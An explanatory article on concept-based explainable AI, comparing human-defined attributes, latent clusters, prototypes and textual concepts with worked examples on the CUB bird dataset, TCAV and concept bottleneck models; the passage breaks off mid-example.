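# Four kinds of concepts in explainable AI: human-defined attributes, latent clusters, prototypes and textual embeddings

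## Explaining a classifier through concepts, and the four kinds

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods explain a neural network's prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties of the input above the level of pixels or words, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of a wing or the texture of a coat. For example, they might explain an image classifier's choice of bird species with "hooked beak, dark throat". Researchers have drawn these concepts from four sources: attributes that people define, groupings in the network's internal representations, examples from the training data, and phrases from written descriptions of the classes.

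### What a map of important pixels leaves out

Saliency maps were the usual way to explain an image classifier before concept-based explanations, and they are still common. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) defines a saliency map as one that gives each pixel a value, with high values marking the locations that matter for the model's prediction. Some methods compute these values from gradients, which measure how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how much the score drops.

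Suppose a photograph shows a black-footed albatross, a seabird with a hooked beak, and the map is brightest on the beak. The user knows that those pixels mattered. But the hook, length, colour and surface of the beak all occupy the same pixels, so the user can't tell from the map which of them mattered.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of the same dog photograph. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. Rudin adds that researchers often show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which some gradient-based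 maps did not change after the experimenters randomised the network's parameters.

Attribution maps can still be useful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a user study with a husky-or-wolf classifier, in which every attribution map tested helped people more than a control map that did not depend on the model. In a second task, people learned from the maps to distinguish types of leaves that they could not tell apart at the start. A location can be enough to explain a prediction, for example when a classifier relies on the background and ignores the animal. It is not enough when several properties share one location, which is normal in bird identification.

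### The photograph and its dataset

The classifier in the albatross example was trained on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Poeta and colleagues list 17 works that used CUB, more than for any other dataset in their overview. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 photographs of 200 species through Flickr's image search and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). The usual split, documented by TensorFlow, has 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

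CUB is attractive for concept research because of its extra labels. Workers answered 28 questions about each bird, covering 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part. The workers also marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, in every photograph.

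These labels are noisy. Wah and colleagues warn that attributes and part positions invite more error and subjectivity than species names do. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) therefore kept 112 attributes and set each one by majority vote within a species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The vote removes stray errors, but it also makes each label describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so an albatross whose head is hidden still gets the species' beak label.

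Caltech, which hosts CUB, also warns that the dataset shares photographs with ImageNet, a much larger collection on which researchers often pretrain their networks. A pretrained network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test images.

### The network in two parts

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each class. For explanations in terms of concepts it helps to cut the network at some layer and write

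f(x) = g(h(x)).

The first part, h, turns the image into a list of numbers, and the second part, g, turns that list into class scores. A typical CUB photograph is roughly 500 by 500 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 750,000 numbers in total. The list from h is usually far shorter, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and g may be as simple as one weighted sum per class.

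The latent space is the space of all lists that h can return. Each layer has its own, so moving the cut changes the latent space. A vector that represents something in such a space is an embedding, so z = h(x) is the embedding of the photograph x. Many papers, including *Concept frustration* (2026), call z an activation vector. Texts can also have embeddings, and some models learn to place images and phrases in the same space.

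To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers often use the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling u doesn't change the result, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

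A similar weighted sum can test whether the embedding contains information about a property. Take a few hundred photographs with the label "hooked beak" and a few hundred without it, leave the network untouched, and compute h(x) for each. Then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

comes out close to 1 for the hooked beaks and close to 0 for the rest. This small extra classifier is a linear probe. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: a weighted sum of 2 becomes 0.88, a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. The result s(x) is an example of a concept score, the number that tells how strongly a concept is present in an input according to the method.

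The probe is named after its labels, but fitting it does not force w to respond to the hook itself. If most of the hooked beaks in the examples belong to seabirds, a probe that reacts to open water would also score well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of this confirmation bias, in which users assume that a probe has captured the concept they had in mind.

### Explaining a finished network, or building the concepts in

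A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. The linear probe is the standard tool. An explainable-by-design model computes concept scores as a step in making its prediction. The best-known example is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts a vector c(x) of concept scores and then predicts the class from those scores alone, so f(x) = g(c(x)). Koh and colleagues write this as f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the class.

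*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows that a probe and a bottleneck can perform the same operation, a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates passed through σ. The analyst fits a probe after the network has been trained, using additional labels, whereas the developer of a bottleneck includes the concept labels in the training objective. Koh and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on CUB, where linear probes on a standard network got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong on average and bottleneck models got between 3.1 and 3.4 per cent wrong.

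Rudin argues for building interpretability in for a different reason. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it; since the explanation does not match perfectly, it must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that agrees closely with a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model works. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, its predictions correlate with race, so a second model that uses race could reproduce them quite well. Rudin's criticism is aimed at stand-in models that imitate outputs, and it applies somewhat less to a probe, which reads the network's own embedding. But a probe can still recover "hooked beak" from h(x) when g makes no use of it. Poeta and colleagues accordingly say the main drawback of post-hoc methods is that they cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts.

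The phrase "by design" is also a slight overstatement. In a CBM, the user can follow how the concept scores lead to the class, but a deep network still computes those scores from the pixels. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, call this selective interpretability. The user can intervene by setting the score for "hooked beak" to 0 by hand, and the new species prediction shows directly what the score contributes. Koh and colleagues note that this intervention changes the model's value for the beak but reveals nothing about what a different beak would do to a real bird. The drawbacks are that the developer has to train or retrain the model and that some designs lose accuracy.

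Some borderline methods take a trained network and modify one of its layers to represent concepts. Poeta and colleagues classify the result as explainable by design, which is reasonable because the model people then use contains the concepts.

### Three forms of explanation

Methods that use the same concepts can still give the user different explanations. Poeta and colleagues distinguish three forms of explanation, and many methods provide more than one.

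A class-concept relation links a concept to an output class through either an importance score or a logical rule. In one rule from the survey, the class "black-footed albatross" corresponds to the combination of a hooked bill, medium size and no white throat. These relations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering how the model treats the class in general.

A node-concept association links a concept to one unit inside the network. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the matching as a search. The search treats the unit and each candidate concept as functions that give every image a value, then picks the concept whose values across a set of test images are most similar to the unit's. One simple measure of similarity is the share of images on which the two agree. The candidates can also be phrases. *Interpretable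 and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which a separate image-and-text model supplies the values for each phrase. The search can only return a concept on the list, so a unit that responds to hooked beaks will get some other label if hooked beaks are not among the candidates. A CBM needs no search because the developer assigned each unit its concept in advance.

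The last form is concept visualisation, a picture of the concept in terms of the input. For "hooked beak", it may look just like a saliency map, but the bright pixels account for the concept score instead of the class score. For a concept without a name, a picture is often the only way to find out what it might be.

### Where the terms come from

Surveys classify this literature in several ways. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, classify methods by whether they need labelled concepts and whether they work before or after training. Poeta and colleagues, in *ACM Computing Surveys*, also classify them by the type of concept, and distinguish four kinds. The table quotes their definitions.

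| Kind | Name in the survey | Definition in the survey | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-defined attribute | Symbolic concept | "Human-defined attribute or abstraction" | Examples that people have labelled with the attribute |
| Latent cluster | Unsupervised concept basis | "Cluster of similar samples" | A procedure that finds groupings in the latent space |
| Prototype | Prototype | "(Part-of) a training sample" | A network that stores reference examples in its weights |
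| Textual embedding | Textual concept | "Part-of a textual description of a main class" | Descriptions, usually from a language model, and a text encoder |

The definition of the unsupervised kind is narrower than its use in practice. Lee and colleagues note that unsupervised methods look for directions in the latent space as well as cluster centres, and the survey's unsupervised category includes several direction-finding methods.

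Not all four kinds of concepts are used in both post-hoc and by-design methods. Symbolic and unsupervised concepts appear in both. The survey's definition requires prototypes to be part of the network's weights, which limits them to by-design methods. For textual concepts, the survey reports only by-design use "so far", but its chapter on emerging trends mentions post-hoc work that derives concept vectors from a user's written description. The restriction therefore reflects when the survey was written more than any limit of textual concepts.

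The survey covers papers from 2017 to July 2023 in leading AI conferences and journals, plus influential works they cite. Its two main tables list 42 methods, of which 37 work on images and nearly all are for classification, so in practice the taxonomy is for image classifiers. Only two of the 42 use textual concepts. The cutoff explains much of this small number, since Knab and colleagues, who reviewed CBM papers through 2025, count 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. The four definitions can still organise the newer work, but the survey's proportions no longer describe the field.

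For the photograph of the albatross, the four kinds of explanation would look roughly like this:

- **Human-defined attribute:** the score for "hooked beak" is high, and this score counts towards "black-footed albatross".
- **Latent cluster:** one patch of the photograph falls into an unnamed group with patches from other photographs, most of which show dark, curved shapes, and belonging to this group raises the score for the species.
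- **Prototype:** the beak in this photograph closely resembles the beak in one particular training photograph of a black-footed albatross.
- **Textual embedding:** the embedding of the photograph lies close to that of the phrase "a seabird with a large hooked beak", which carries a positive weight for the species.

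## What makes something a concept

In the four explanations of the albatross photograph, a concept is an attribute, a group of image patches, a piece of a training photograph or a phrase. Two formal definitions are meant to cover all four. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille founded in the 1980s, defines a concept as a set of objects paired with the attributes they share. In a newer definition, written for explainable AI, a concept is a function that gives every input a score.

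### Objects and the attributes they share

Formal concept analysis starts from a table with a yes or a no in every cell, such as this one:

| | Hooked beak | Dark wings | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | yes | yes | yes |
| Herring gull | yes | no | yes |
| American crow | no | yes | no |

If A is a set of attributes, A′ is the set of all objects that have every attribute in A. If O is a set of objects, O′ is the set of all attributes that every object in O has. The pair (O, A) is a formal concept if O′ = A and A′ = O.

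"Dark wings" defines a formal concept because the albatross and the crow, the only birds in the table with dark wings, share no other attribute. "Hooked beak" alone does not, because the two birds that have one, the albatross and the gull, also share webbed feet. Their formal concept is the pair of {albatross, gull} and {hooked beak, webbed feet}. The table contains two more concepts: the albatross with all three attributes, and all three birds with the empty set, since they have no attribute in common. The concepts depend on which birds are in the table. If we add a loggerhead shrike, which has a hooked beak and dark wings but no webbed feet, "hooked beak" becomes a concept of its own.

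Poeta and colleagues give this definition in an appendix, along with a supposedly equivalent test in which applying the operation twice should return each set unchanged (A″ = A and O″ = O). The test is weaker than the definition, because the sets {albatross, crow} and {hooked beak, webbed feet} both pass it even though the crow has neither attribute.

Following the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, the survey calls this the broadest possible definition of a concept and claims that it covers all four kinds, depending on what one takes as the attributes. This is true of human-defined attributes, since CUB's majority-vote labels already form such a table. For the other kinds, someone has to make the table first. A cluster, for example, has members but no list of attributes. An analyst could add the column "belongs to cluster 7", but it would only repeat the membership list without showing what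 the members have in common.

Methods that use phrases or prototypes raise a further difficulty because they return degrees of similarity. Suppose the phrase "a seabird with a large hooked beak" has a similarity of 0.31 to the albatross photograph, 0.28 to the gull and 0.19 to the crow. Only the albatross fits the phrase at a threshold of 0.3, but lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds the gull and changes the formal concepts. Fuzzy versions of formal concept analysis replace yes and no with degrees, but they still start from a given list of attributes. The survey's claim therefore holds only after an analyst has chosen the attributes and the thresholds, and making that choice is much of what a concept-based method is supposed to do.

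### A score for every input

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function c from the set of all possible inputs to the interval [0, 1], where 0 means absent and 1 means present. A method computes an estimate of it in three steps:

c(x) = σ(π(h(x))).

As before, h(x) is the embedding of the input. The probe π extracts whatever represents the concept in that embedding, which may be a number, a vector or a map of the image. The activation function σ then turns the result into a single number between 0 and 1. In the linear probe for "hooked beak", π is the weighted sum.

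Several methods fit this form. TCAV, a post-hoc method for human-defined attributes, also uses a weighted sum, but its σ returns 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In ICE, which finds directions in the latent space without labels, π returns one coefficient for each location in the image. To get a concept in the strict sense, the analyst must also choose a σ, for example one that averages the coefficients and squashes the average. In ProtoPNet, a network built around prototypes, π returns the similarity to a stored image patch, and in LaBo, a bottleneck model built from phrases, it returns the similarity to a phrase's embedding.

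In a concept bottleneck model, π picks out one coordinate. Kůr and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the class layer receives the concept scores. In the other, it receives the weighted sums before σ converts them to scores. The difference can matter to a user. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but the sums behind them are about 4.6 and 9.2, so when the class layer receives the sums, the concept counts about twice as much towards the class in one photograph as in the other.

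The function definition separates "hooked beak" from "webbed feet" even if the dataset contains no bird like the shrike, which has a hooked beak but not webbed feet, because the two functions differ on some possible image. But it also counts almost anything as a concept, including the brightness of the top left pixel and the function that returns 0.5 for every photograph. Kůr and colleagues also prove bounds on how much of a model's output a set of concepts can fail to recover, but these bounds do not measure whether anyone can understand the concepts.

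### Theories of human concepts

*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) uses a definition from cognitive science, in which a concept is a mental representation that lets people categorise things, supports generalisation and communication, and stays stable across encounters and individuals. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what form such a representation takes. Four of their theories resemble the kinds of concept in explainable AI, and one pair shares a name, but no match is exact.

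The oldest theory is that a concept is a definition, a list of features that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. Formal concept analysis likewise counts an object as an instance of a concept exactly when it has all the concept's attributes. Explanations by human-defined attributes also list features, but a concept bottleneck model usually adds up weighted attribute scores, so no single attribute is necessary. An albatross with a hidden beak can still get a high total. The attribute "hooked beak" has no definition either, and the workers who labeled the CUB bird dataset judged it by looking at the photographs.

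In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch's experiments made the theory that concepts are definitions hard to defend. People consistently rate some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin, for instance, as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found in 1975 that the better examples share more attributes with the rest of the category. In this tradition, the prototype is the centre of a graded category and need not be any actual bird. Rosch later cautioned that the word was shorthand for people's graded judgments and made no claim about what the mind stores. In explainable AI, by contrast, a prototype is a stored piece of one particular photograph, which training keeps because it helps to separate the classes. A rare but distinctive wing patch could serve that purpose well. The average of a cluster is closer to Rosch's idea of a prototype than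 these stored pieces are.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store individual examples and compare each new item with all of them. Their model calculates similarity by multiplying one value per feature, which is 1 for a match and a number between 0 and 1 for a mismatch. If that number is 0.2, a stored bird that differs from the new one in one feature has a similarity of 0.2, and one that differs in two features has a similarity of 0.04. One close match therefore outweighs four poorer ones. Of psychological models, this is the closest to a prototype network, which also classifies by comparing new items with stored cases. But the network keeps only a small selection of image patches and adds their weighted similarities, so several mediocre matches can make up for the lack of a close one.

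Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) describes concepts geometrically. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as hue, brightness and size, and a natural property is a convex region, which means that anything lying between two members is also a member. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, produces convex regions by assigning each point to the nearest of several centres. A linear probe with a threshold also divides the latent space into two convex halves. However, Gärdenfors's dimensions have meanings, and distances in his spaces reflect how similar things seem to people. A network's latent space comes from training on a task, which guarantees neither property. The probe's half of the space also has no centre. Its score keeps rising as the embedding moves further in the probe's direction, so the highest-scoring beak may be an extreme case instead of a typical one.

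Textual embeddings have no close counterpart among these theories. They use words that people share, which helps with communication, but human concepts also combine into new ones by systematic rules. Shani points out that making a concept explicit in a model, as in a bottleneck, does not guarantee that it will combine this way.

### Three conditions for an explanation

A score can satisfy a formal definition, and resemble a human concept, without explaining anything. A concept explains a prediction only if:

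1. a person can tell which property the concept stands for;
2. the concept score tracks that property;
3. the model's output depends on the score in the way the explanation shows.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) ask for two qualities, understandability and faithfulness to the model, and argue that they are independent. These correspond roughly to conditions 1 and 3. Condition 2 covers the link between them, since a user can understand a name and the model can depend on the score even if the name has little to do with the score.

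An invented network shows that each condition can fail while the other two hold. Its embedding has two numbers: z₁, which is 1 if the beak is hooked and 0 otherwise, and z₂, which is 1 if the picture contains open water and 0 otherwise. The class score for "black-footed albatross" is 3z₂, so the beak doesn't affect it. For an albatross over the sea, the embedding is (1, 1) and the class score is 3.

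Suppose an explanation labels z₁ "hooked beak" and presents it as the reason for the prediction. The name is clear and z₁ tracks beaks without error, but setting z₁ to 0 leaves the class score at 3, so condition 3 fails.

Suppose the explanation reports z₂ as "hooked beak", perhaps because every hooked beak in the analyst's examples belonged to a bird at sea. The name is still clear, and setting the score to 0 lowers the class score from 3 to 0, as the explanation implies. But condition 2 fails, because the reported score is 0 for an albatross standing on sand with its beak in full view.

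Finally, suppose the explanation shows z₂ without a name, illustrated by nine high-scoring photographs of seabirds over water. The score tracks open water exactly and the output depends on it, but condition 1 fails because the user can't tell whether the concept is the water, the hooked beaks or the webbed feet. With the name "open water", the same score meets all three conditions, and the user would also learn that the network classifies birds poorly.

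Bjøru and colleagues accept that condition 1, understandability, depends on who receives the explanation. An ornithologist, for example, will recognise a property that most people would miss. They also warn that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believe. Users who are asked whether an explanation makes sense to them may therefore approve one that fails condition 2 or 3.

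Stability could be a fourth condition. Shani reports that only a fraction of the features that one discovery method finds in language models reappear when researchers retrain the method from a different random start, and suggests that stability might help distinguish what a model really encodes from what merely correlates with a probe. Stability is useful evidence, especially for a general claim about how networks represent birds. But an explanation of one prediction concerns one trained network. It can correctly say that the network used open water even if a retrained copy would use something else.

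Attributes and phrases are named before they are scored, so the main doubt is whether they meet condition 2. Clusters and prototypes start as a group or an image patch, and nobody can test condition 2 until someone has determined which property that group or patch represents. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe how a user who sees two red, round objects may think that the model matched them by colour when it matched them by shape. Whether a concept meets condition 3 depends less on its kind than on whether the model computes its output from the concept scores.

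### Cases between the kinds

The four kinds are easy to separate in the albatross example and harder to separate in some real methods.

When an analyst names a latent cluster, it's better to treat the cluster as an unsupervised concept, and the name as a hypothesis about what it contains. For example, an analyst might look at the patches in cluster 7 and label them "dark hooked beak". This label resembles a human-defined attribute, but nobody used that attribute to form the cluster. The analyst can test the hypothesis by collecting new photographs, labelling the beaks and checking whether the cluster contains the dark hooked ones.

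A prototype can be the centre of a cluster. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) study KMEx, which takes a trained image classifier, runs k-means separately on the embeddings of each class and calls the centres prototypes. These replace the network's last layer, and a new photograph gets the class of the nearest centre. On CUB, this version reached 78.6 per cent test accuracy, against 79.1 for the original network. But a centre is an average and may not match the embedding of any training photograph, so KMEx's prototypes do not meet the survey's definition of a prototype as a training sample or part of one. The user sees the nearest training example instead. Other algorithms, such as k-medoids, only accept actual data points as centres, so their centres would also meet the survey's definition.

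Boubekki and Clemmensen also show that a vector can be a prototype mathematically without being representative of its class. The last layer of an ordinary classifier compares the embedding with one weight vector per class, so those weight vectors are mathematically prototypes. On CUB, however, their average cosine similarity to the embeddings of their own class was 0.51, whereas a single k-means centre per class reached 0.93.

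The prototypes in *ProDG* (2026) are even further from the training data. The method uses an image generator to make synthetic prototypes from the weights of a frozen model and needs no photographs.

An attribute can also get its score from text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions in a shared space. They fitted a linear map that turns another network's embedding of a photograph into an approximation of CLIP's embedding of the same photograph:

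W h(x) + b ≈ CLIP(x).

They could then compare the mapped embedding with CLIP's embedding of any phrase. On RIVAL10, a dataset with attribute labels, they computed attribute scores this way and used the labels only to check the result. The scores had an AUROC of 0.8, meaning a random photograph with the attribute scored higher than a random one without it about 80 per cent of the time. They were thus using text to score attributes that people had defined. The survey defines a textual concept as a piece of a description of a class, which does not fit every phrase they used. For example, "in a tree" describes a setting.

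These cases arise because the taxonomy combines where a term comes from with how the method computes its score. Methods that get their terms from the same source usually compute scores in the same way, but not always. The four kinds are most useful for classifying where terms come from, with the computation of the score described separately.

### Prototypes and phrases for a finished network

Several methods conflict with the survey's restriction of prototypes to by-design models, but some apparent counterexamples are weak. MMD-critic selects a small set of examples whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset. ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) also gives each selected example an importance weight. But *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) notes that MMD-critic works "before the model" and analyses only the data. Its prototypes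 would therefore be the same for any classifier.

Selecting prototypes explains the model when the selection is made in the model's latent space, and Poché and colleagues list this among post-hoc uses of prototypes. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) went further and decomposed the last layer of a trained classifier into part-prototypes from which they could reconstruct it precisely. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) overlooked this work in *EPIC* when they described their method as the first to use prototypes post hoc.

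EPIC relies on a simple piece of algebra. Let v be the embedding just before the last layer, and let A be that layer's weights, so that the class scores are Av. Insert an invertible matrix U and compensate for it in the weights:

(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = Av.

The predictions stay the same, but the coordinates, or channels, of the embedding are new. The prototypes of a channel are the five training photographs that activate it most strongly. For the network's original channels, these photographs looked almost random, so Borycki and colleagues trained U to increase a measure they call purity. They compute a channel's purity at the image location where the channel is most active, dividing its value by the length of the whole vector of channel values. The second channel has a purity of 4/5 = 0.8 for the vector (3, 4) and 1 for (0, 5).

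Methods like this refute the restriction, but they leave room for doubt about condition 3. Every invertible U gives an exact account of the same prediction. One U might split a class score of 3 into contributions of 2 and 1, while another might assign all 3 to a single channel. EPIC chooses the U that makes the prototypes most coherent. This is a reason to expect readable prototypes, but it isn't evidence that the network uses those channels rather than others. *DGPExplainer* (2026), a paper on graph neural networks, warns in general terms that prototypes extracted after training may be artefacts of the extraction method.

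Textual concepts were already used post hoc during the survey's period. Moayeri and colleagues posted their method for frozen networks in May 2023, two months before the cutoff. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, a 2025 paper, uses the same kind of linear map to choose phrases that explain a classifier's individual predictions. As with any probe, a close match between a phrase and an embedding does not show that the classifier's last layer uses the property the phrase describes.

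### Whether human words are enough

Condition 1 assumes that people have, or can get, some understanding of the property behind a score. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words often won't provide it, because human and machine concepts overlap only in part. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with a move against Lee Sedol that may have rested on a pattern nobody has named. The paper also cites work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

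Familiar words can also mislead. When researchers found a unit in a language model that correlated with positive and negative reviews, they called it a "sentiment neuron". Readers may assume from the name that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with the M for "machine", as a reminder that the difference between the machine's concept and the human one still needs investigation. More generally, they recommend coining new words for machine concepts, at a level of detail that makes them worth reusing, and combining them with ordinary language.

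They tried this with the language model Gemma, adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only that word's embedding while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The word was meant to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer, so they trained it on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when a prompt asked for extremely good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for extremely "not good" ones. A request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal on safety grounds, and refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scored answers. The gap in scores is modest, and the experiment demonstrates control better than understanding. The researchers explained the word's meaning in ordinary English, describing the "good" answer as effusive and rich in language.

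One objection the paper discusses is that existing words are sufficient if we allow long descriptions. It concedes that such a description may exist for any concept, but replies that using it would be cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This is a fair defence of new words, but it weakens the claim in the paper's title. The claim becomes that understanding AI in existing words is inefficient rather than impossible, which is easier to believe.

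Another objection is that the gap will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen it, since by definition we don't know how to do what they do. This doesn't quite follow, because a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but uses only operations that people have named. The chess study is stronger evidence because it identified particular concepts that experts lacked.

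Other critics would skip concepts and aim for a complete map of the network's mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the animal. They add that even a complete map requires choosing a level of description, from layers down to atoms.

Their evidence comes from board games and language models, so it does not show how much a bird classifier relies on properties that have no names. If it relies on many, explanations by attributes and phrases will miss them or substitute the nearest available word, while a cluster or a prototype could at least identify them. A new word for such a cluster would help only once people had learned to use it. Researchers could test whether people have learned the word by teaching it with a few examples and asking them to predict the cluster's score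 on new photographs.

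## Attributes that people define

Human-defined attributes have names and usually labels, which makes them the easiest kind of concept to check. Researchers mainly use them either to test whether a trained network responds to an attribute, for which TCAV is the standard method, or to train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the attribute labels.

### Testing a finished network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a class score responds to an attribute of the user's choice. To test whether "hooked beak" matters for the class "black-footed albatross", an analyst takes four steps:

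1. Collect photographs of hooked beaks and a set of random photographs. Some of the original experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Choose a layer, compute the embedding h(x) of every photograph, and fit a linear probe that separates the two sets. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. It points away from the random photographs and towards the hooked beaks.
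3. For each albatross photograph, compute how fast the class score changes when the embedding moves a tiny step along v.
4. Report the share of albatross photographs for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 3 is a directional derivative. If g is the part of the network after the chosen layer and gₖ is its score for class k, then

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇gₖ lists how fast the class score changes with each coordinate of the embedding. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) has S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and one with gradient (1, −1) has S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 albatross photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

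The TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. It also describes the whole class and doesn't show how much the beak contributed to any single prediction. If g is just one weighted sum per class, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Values in between require a layer further from the output.

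Any two sets of images produce some vector v, even if the concept images are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They accept the result only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the results that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected.

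The test removes unstable results, but a stable result can still be about the wrong property. The invented network's embedding has one coordinate for hooked beaks and one for open water, and its albatross score is three times the water coordinate. With clean examples, v is (1, 0) plus a small random error. S is close to zero and can have either sign, so the TCAV score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run, and the test correctly finds no relation. But if most of the hooked beaks in the examples belong to birds at sea, v is closer to (0.7, 0.7). S is about 2.1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 in every run, and the result passes the test even though the beak has no effect on the albatross score.

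Kim and colleagues suggest two checks on what v represents. One is to sort other images by their similarity to v. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEO examples included suits and ties. The other is a relative version of TCAV that compares two chosen sets. An analyst could remove most of the water's influence on v by comparing hooked beaks at sea with straight beaks at sea, but only if she already suspected that the water was affecting v.

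### Training a bottleneck

To train a CBM, the developer needs a class label y and attribute labels a₁, a₂ and so on for every training photograph. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per attribute, and minimise

L = L_class(g(c(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_attribute(cⱼ(x), aⱼ),

added up over the training photographs. Here c(x) is the vector of attribute scores, g turns it into class scores, and λ sets how much the attributes count.

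For yes-or-no attributes and classes, each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A score of 0.9 for a hooked beak that is present gives a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. A score of 0.2 for a white throat that is absent gives a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the model gives the right species a probability of 0.7, the class loss is 0.36. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for the bird dataset CUB. If each of the 112 attributes has a loss of about 0.16, together they add 112 × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.18 to the training loss, about half as much as the species adds.

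Joint training minimises both losses at once. In sequential training, the developer fits the attribute scores first and then fits the class layer to those scores. In independent training, the developer fits the class layer to the true attribute labels, and the layer receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. On CUB, the joint model misidentified the species in 19.9 per cent of images, the sequential model in 24.3 per cent and the independent model in 24.0 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network.

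The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in the paper's other task, grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten attributes such as bone spurs. The joint and sequential models had a slightly lower error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3), and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. One likely reason is that radiologists use those ten attributes to assign the grade. No one defines a bird species by 112 visible attributes, so the list omits some of what separates the species.

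Attributes can also make a model rely less on accidental cues. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and shuffling them for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 63 per cent of test images, and the bottleneck models in 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

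### Correcting a score by hand

Suppose a CBM gives the albatross photograph a score of 0.9 for "hooked beak" and 0.2 for "white throat", and the class layer's weights for "black-footed albatross" are 2.0 and −1.5. Ignoring all other attributes, the class score is

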